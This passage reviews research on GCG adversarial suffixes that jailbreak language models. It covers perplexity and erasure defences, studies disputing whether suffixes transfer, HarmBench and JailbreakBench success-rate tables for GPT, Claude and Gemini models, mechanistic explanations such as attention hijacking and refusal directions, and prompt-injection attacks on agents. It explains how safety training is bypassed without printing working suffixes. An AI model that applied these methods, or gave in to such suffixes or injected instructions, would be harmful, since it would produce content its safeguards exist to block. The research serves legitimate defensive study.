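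According to Science News, Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland and colleagues showed in a paper posted on September 1, 2023, that such filtering could detect these attacks. But on October 23, Sicheng Zhu, also at Maryland, and colleagues described a way to produce readable text that passed perplexity tests and had a similar effect on models. A perplexity filter remains useful against plain GCG suffixes, but a strict threshold may reject legitimate messages that also look improbable, such as fragments of computer code.

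Aounon Kumar of Harvard and colleagues proposed a defence with a guarantee. Their program systematically deletes tokens from a message and checks what remains after each deletion. If the attacker has only added text to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions will be the bare request, which the system can recognize and refuse. For a suffix of at most 20 tokens, deleting one token at a time from the end takes 21 checks, including one of the full message. The number grows quickly if the added text can be longer or appear anywhere in the message, and checking long messages would slow a chatbot down. The guarantee also depends on the system recognizing the bare request, and it does not cover an attacker who rewrites the request itself.

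## Later tests of whether the suffixes transfer

In April 2024, Meade, Patel and Reddy, of McGill University and the Mila institute, disputed the claim of transfer in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They tried new suffixes on 13 open models and found that the suffixes hardly ever worked on the models with the most thorough safety training. The journal TACL published a revised version in August 2025 under a milder title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

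The claim also became milder. The researchers called triggers, their word for suffixes, "not universal" in the first abstract and "not consistently transferable" in the second. The new wording is more accurate because "universal" usually describes a suffix that works on many requests, as many of theirs did. They call transfer inconsistent when suffixes from one set of source models fail on most other models, so a suffix could work on several models and still transfer inconsistently.

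### Thirteen open models and the gain in ASR

Meade and colleagues ran GCG on three sets of source models from the 2023 paper: Vicuna-7B alone, both sizes of Vicuna, and both sizes of Vicuna and of Guanaco. They made three suffixes from each set. Each search used 25 AdvBench requests, and they tested the suffixes on the same 25, so any failures weren't due to unfamiliar requests. They used Llama Guard to judge the replies.

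Six of the 13 target models are preference-optimized: two sizes of Gemma, two sizes of Llama-2-Chat and two versions of Starling. Their developers used RLHF and DPO to train them for safety on judgments of which answers are better. The other seven are fine-tuned only and learned to refuse by imitating example answers: two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco, plus Koala, MPT-7B-Chat and OpenChat.

Meade and colleagues measured the gain in ASR, which is the success rate with the suffix minus the success rate for the request alone. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for attacks and defences, shows why the gain is more informative than the raw rate. The open model Zephyr-7B fulfilled 83.0% of 200 harmful requests without a suffix and 78.6% with transferred suffixes, so the suffixes made it slightly less compliant, for a gain of −4.4 points. Meade and colleagues count negative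 gains as zero, which can overstate a suffix's effectiveness but never understate it.

### What transferred and what did not

The 2024 version reports a mean gain of zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and Starling-7B-beta. The journal version describes the mean gains as close to zero on all six preference-optimized models. Suffixes from two of the three source sets had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and those built only on Vicuna also worked on Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B. OpenChat resisted the suffixes even though it was fine-tuned without preference optimization.

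The researchers then built suffixes on the preference-optimized models themselves, using six single models and three pairs. The suffixes did not transfer consistently from any of these nine sources. Suffixes from the 7B version of Llama-2-Chat failed on the 13B version, and vice versa.

However, many of these suffixes barely worked on their own source model, which makes them a poor test of transfer. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, they raised the rate of harmful replies by an average of 4 points, or one request in 25. Two of the three suffixes got no harmful replies, so the third must have worked on about three requests. *AnchorRep* reports similar difficulty with a newer model, Llama-3-8B. GCG suffixes optimized directly on it succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 77% on Mistral.

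The journal version adds tests of two other automatic attacks, BEAST and AutoDAN, which also transferred inconsistently. These results are weaker evidence because Meade and colleagues could not reproduce the attacks' published success rates. On new requests to Vicuna-7B, they measured 35.8% success for BEAST, compared with the 84.4% originally reported.

### Refusals without robustness

Meade and colleagues also tested whether a model can become robust by imitation. They fine-tuned the Llama-2-7B base model on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. According to the 2024 version of their paper, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of requests across five safety benchmarks, compared with 0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1.0% for the preference-optimized Starling-7B-beta.

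The imitator therefore looked about as safe as the model it copied, but it had learned to refuse harmful requests without learning to resist suffixes. After 100 rounds of GCG run directly on each model, the gain was at least 40 points on the imitator and still zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-beta. The searches on such fine-tuned-only models used only AdvBench, but the resulting suffixes also worked on requests from other benchmarks, including requests for hate speech.

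The paper's one controlled comparison doesn't support the idea that preference optimization makes models robust. The researchers trained two versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same dataset, one by fine-tuning and one with DPO, and GCG broke both about equally easily. They suggest that the model or the dataset may have been too small for DPO to work well.

Other models don't fit the pattern either. Zephyr's developers used DPO to make it more helpful, not to make it refuse harmful requests, and it complied with most of them. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* found that suffixes transferred between requests more successfully on Qwen 2.5, which had preference training, than on Vicuna, which had none. What a model is trained to refuse, and how thoroughly, probably matters more than whether the training uses preference judgments.

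Training against suffixes has a clearer effect. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral base model while GCG kept updating a pool of attacks on it. Transferred suffixes then worked on 0% of 400 requests, and on 61.1% for Zephyr, which has the same base model. An attack in which another language model rewrites the request still succeeded 48.0% of the time, so the protection was fairly specific to suffixes.

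### How far the two papers disagree

Meade and colleagues say their results don't contradict the 2023 data, and they don't claim that transferable suffixes cannot exist for preference-optimized models. To check the first point, they repeated part of the original experiment. They built three suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco with 500 rounds of GCG, tried them on 388 other AdvBench requests and reported the best success rate for each target. They used the 2023 paper's automatic judge, which looks for stock refusal phrases. The results on Guanaco-7B, MPT-7B-Chat and Vicuna were similar to the originals, but none of the suffixes transferred to Llama-2-7B-Chat.

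*JailbreakBench* (2024), another benchmark, compared several judges with human labels on 300 examples. The phrase-matching judge labelled 64.2% of the harmless examples as harmful, while Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful ones. Although these two judges err in opposite directions, neither detected any transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the choice of judge can't explain the failure on that model.

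Llama Guard may still have understated the gains on other models, but it probably would not have hidden a sizeable effect completely. Suppose the suffixes from one source set worked 10% of the time and Llama Guard missed 61% of the successes. Three suffixes and 25 requests give 75 replies. If the replies were independent, the chance that it would flag none of them is (1 − 0.10 × 0.39)⁷⁵, or about 5%. Meade and colleagues also checked 256 of its labels by hand and found fairly good agreement.

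Meade and colleagues also used different requests, drawn from a less repetitive selection of AdvBench, because 25 of the original requests contain the word "bomb". Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct harmful behaviours in the full set. Some of the "new" requests in the 2023 tests were therefore close to ones already used in the search, which probably made the suffixes look more universal than they were. But returning to the original requests did not produce any transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat.

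The 24-hour limit on each search allowed about 1,730 rounds on average, more than three times as many as in 2023. An even longer search might have found working suffixes on the preference-optimized models. On Vicuna and Guanaco, the extra rounds may have hurt transfer, since in one of the 2023 runs, success on closed models peaked about halfway through the 500 rounds. The repeat experiment used 500 rounds, but it included only one preference-optimized model.

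The paper gives less attention to two further differences. The researchers used a later version of Vicuna, built on Llama 2 instead of the first LLaMA. The suffixes still failed on Llama-2-Chat, although sharing its base might have been expected to help them transfer. The researchers also gave Llama-2-Chat, Starling and OpenChat a system message, which is an instruction placed before the conversation, telling them to avoid harmful or illegal content. This may be why OpenChat resisted, since transferred suffixes raised its rate from 50.5% to 79.1% in *HarmBench*. However, Gemma also resisted, and it had no system message.

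A mean over three suffixes can also hide one good suffix, and an attacker needs only one. The researchers partly addressed this problem by trying suffixes from 21 source sets and reporting the best set for each target. Even the best sets showed almost no transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-beta.

The main remaining difference between the papers is which models they tested. The 2023 paper's most important evidence came from closed models. Meade and colleagues gave those models little weight, because a company can patch a model without announcing it, and outsiders don't know what filters or system messages it uses. They did reproduce transfer to GPT-3.5, which is preference-optimized, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. A filter for the published suffixes would not have stopped their new ones, though some undisclosed change might have.

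### Measurements on closed models

Mazeika and colleagues tested more closed models. Two of the 2023 researchers, Zou and Wang, took part, so the test was not fully independent. The team built suffixes on the two smaller sizes of Llama-2-Chat and both sizes of Vicuna. A classifier judged the replies by a lenient rule much like the one used in 2023. The table covers the 200 standard requests, which most resemble AdvBench. Rates are in percent and gains in percentage points.

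| Target model | Request alone | With transferred suffix | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 16.5 | 45.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 35.0 | 55.8 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 10.0 | 14.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 7.0 | 21.0 | 14.0 |
| Claude 1 | 1.5 | 11.0 | 9.5 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini Pro | 11.5 | 15.6 | 4.1 |
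| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.0 | 15.2 | 15.2 |

The suffixes clearly transferred to GPT-3.5, but more than half of the 55.8% success rate for its November version came from requests that the model would probably have fulfilled without them. The two GPT-4 versions had similar success rates without a suffix, but the suffixes raised those rates by very different amounts, so a result for "GPT-4" means little without the version. The Claude and Gemini APIs had filters that the researchers could not turn off, which may account for some of the low rates.

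Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open model, is an exception to the pattern that Meade and colleagues found. Although it is preference-optimized, the suffixes worked about as well on it as on the smaller Llama-2-Chat models used to build them, where the rates were 16.8% and 13.0%. On another 100 requests, each with a passage of background text, the suffixes raised the 70B model's rate from 9.0% to 50.1%. Suffixes can therefore transfer within the Llama 2 family, at least when the search for them covers several models at once.

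*JailbreakBench* used 100 requests and built a separate suffix for each one on Vicuna. These suffixes succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 4% of requests to GPT-4. Neither figure subtracts the requests that the model would have fulfilled without a suffix. The GPT-3.5 model was the November 2023 version, which fulfilled 35.0% of the *HarmBench* requests with no suffix, so the gain may have been much less than 47 points. When the researchers put a perplexity filter in front of GPT-3.5, none of the suffixes worked.

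Attack success rates for GPT-3.5 vary widely. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) lists 12% for plain GCG on GPT-3.5 and 0% on GPT-4, while *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists 98.33% for GCG on GPT-3.5. The studies used different versions, requests, suffixes and judges, so no single figure can represent the model. In all of these studies, GPT-3.5 was easier to attack than the GPT-4 models.

### Newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models

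Success rates on more recent models are mostly low. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, published in September 2026, reports raw success rates for GCG attacks of 12.67% on GPT-4o and 1.33% on Claude Sonnet 4.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tests newer models against a different kind of attack, prompt injection. The attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent do a task its user did not ask for. The researchers optimized suffixes for such instructions on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried the ones that worked there on seven other models. Success rates were about 22% to 36% on other Qwen models, but below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 1.9% for suffixes built for one task and 7.7% for universal suffixes.

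The other Qwen models affected included one with 235 billion parameters, so large size did not fully protect them. The injected task may be one the model would do if its own user asked, so these rates don't show how often a suffix can overcome a refusal. Neither set of GCG measurements includes the newest GPT, Claude and Gemini models of late 2026, and low rates on their predecessors are only indirect evidence about the newer models.

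### Why only some suffixes transfer

Recent studies have looked for the cause inside the models. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) examined attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. They made 1,200 suffixes on a small Gemma 2 model and combined them with 741 harmful requests. Chat software puts a few template tokens between the user's message and the model's answer. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to these tokens, almost every attack that had worked failed. They also copied the attention output at these tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

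In successful attacks, the suffix supplied most of the information reaching the last template token, and the harmful request supplied very little. Suffixes that dominated this token more strongly tended to work on more requests, with a moderate correlation of 0.55. Weakening the strongest 1% of the connections from the user's message to the template tokens cut the success rate on Gemma 2 from 60% to 9% and lowered scores on two tests of general ability by about one or two points. These experiments mainly explain why a suffix works on many requests to one model. Other chat models also have template tokens, so the same mechanism might help a suffix transfer between models, but that would need a separate test.

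*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, which Kolter co-wrote, focuses on a model's "refusal direction". To find it, researchers average the model's internal activations at the end of harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones. A suffix's push is the distance it moves a prompt back along this direction, towards the harmless side:

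push = (a · v) − (a′ · v)

Here v is the refusal direction, and a and a′ are the activations without and with the suffix. The researchers generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four open models and tested them on requests other than the ones they were built for. Push was the best predictor of success on every model except Vicuna, where the request's position along the refusal direction predicted it better. With the other factors at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and 37 on Llama 2. Similarity in meaning between the original and new requests had much less effect.

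Push also predicted which suffixes from Llama 3.2 would work on Qwen, multiplying the odds of success by about 4. Too few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 for a useful analysis. When the researchers changed the search to reward push, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. This suggests that push helps cause success and isn't just a sign of it, though the improvement was small.

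These findings suggest a reason suffixes built on Vicuna fail on Llama-2-Chat. The search only has to find a suffix strong enough to overcome Vicuna's weak refusals, and that suffix may be too weak for a better-defended model. This is a guess, because none of these studies measured the strength of the 2023 suffixes on both models.

Transfer also depends on how similar the models are. Angell and colleagues compared all 380 ordered pairs of their 20 open models, using 10,329 prompts made with 33 kinds of jailbreak. They defined a prompt's strength as the average harmfulness score of ten replies from the source model. Strength predicted success on the target model, and predicted it better when the two models represented harmless prompts in similar ways. No pair of very similar models had weak transfer by this measure. These findings may not apply fully to suffixes, because most of the evidence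 concerns other jailbreaks. The study used GCG only in the distillation experiment described earlier.

Other attacks still transfer between recent models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses prompt injections from a public competition. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had broken the much weaker Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, though they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models. Suffixes showed the same asymmetry between Llama 3.2 and Qwen, transferring better in one direction than the other.
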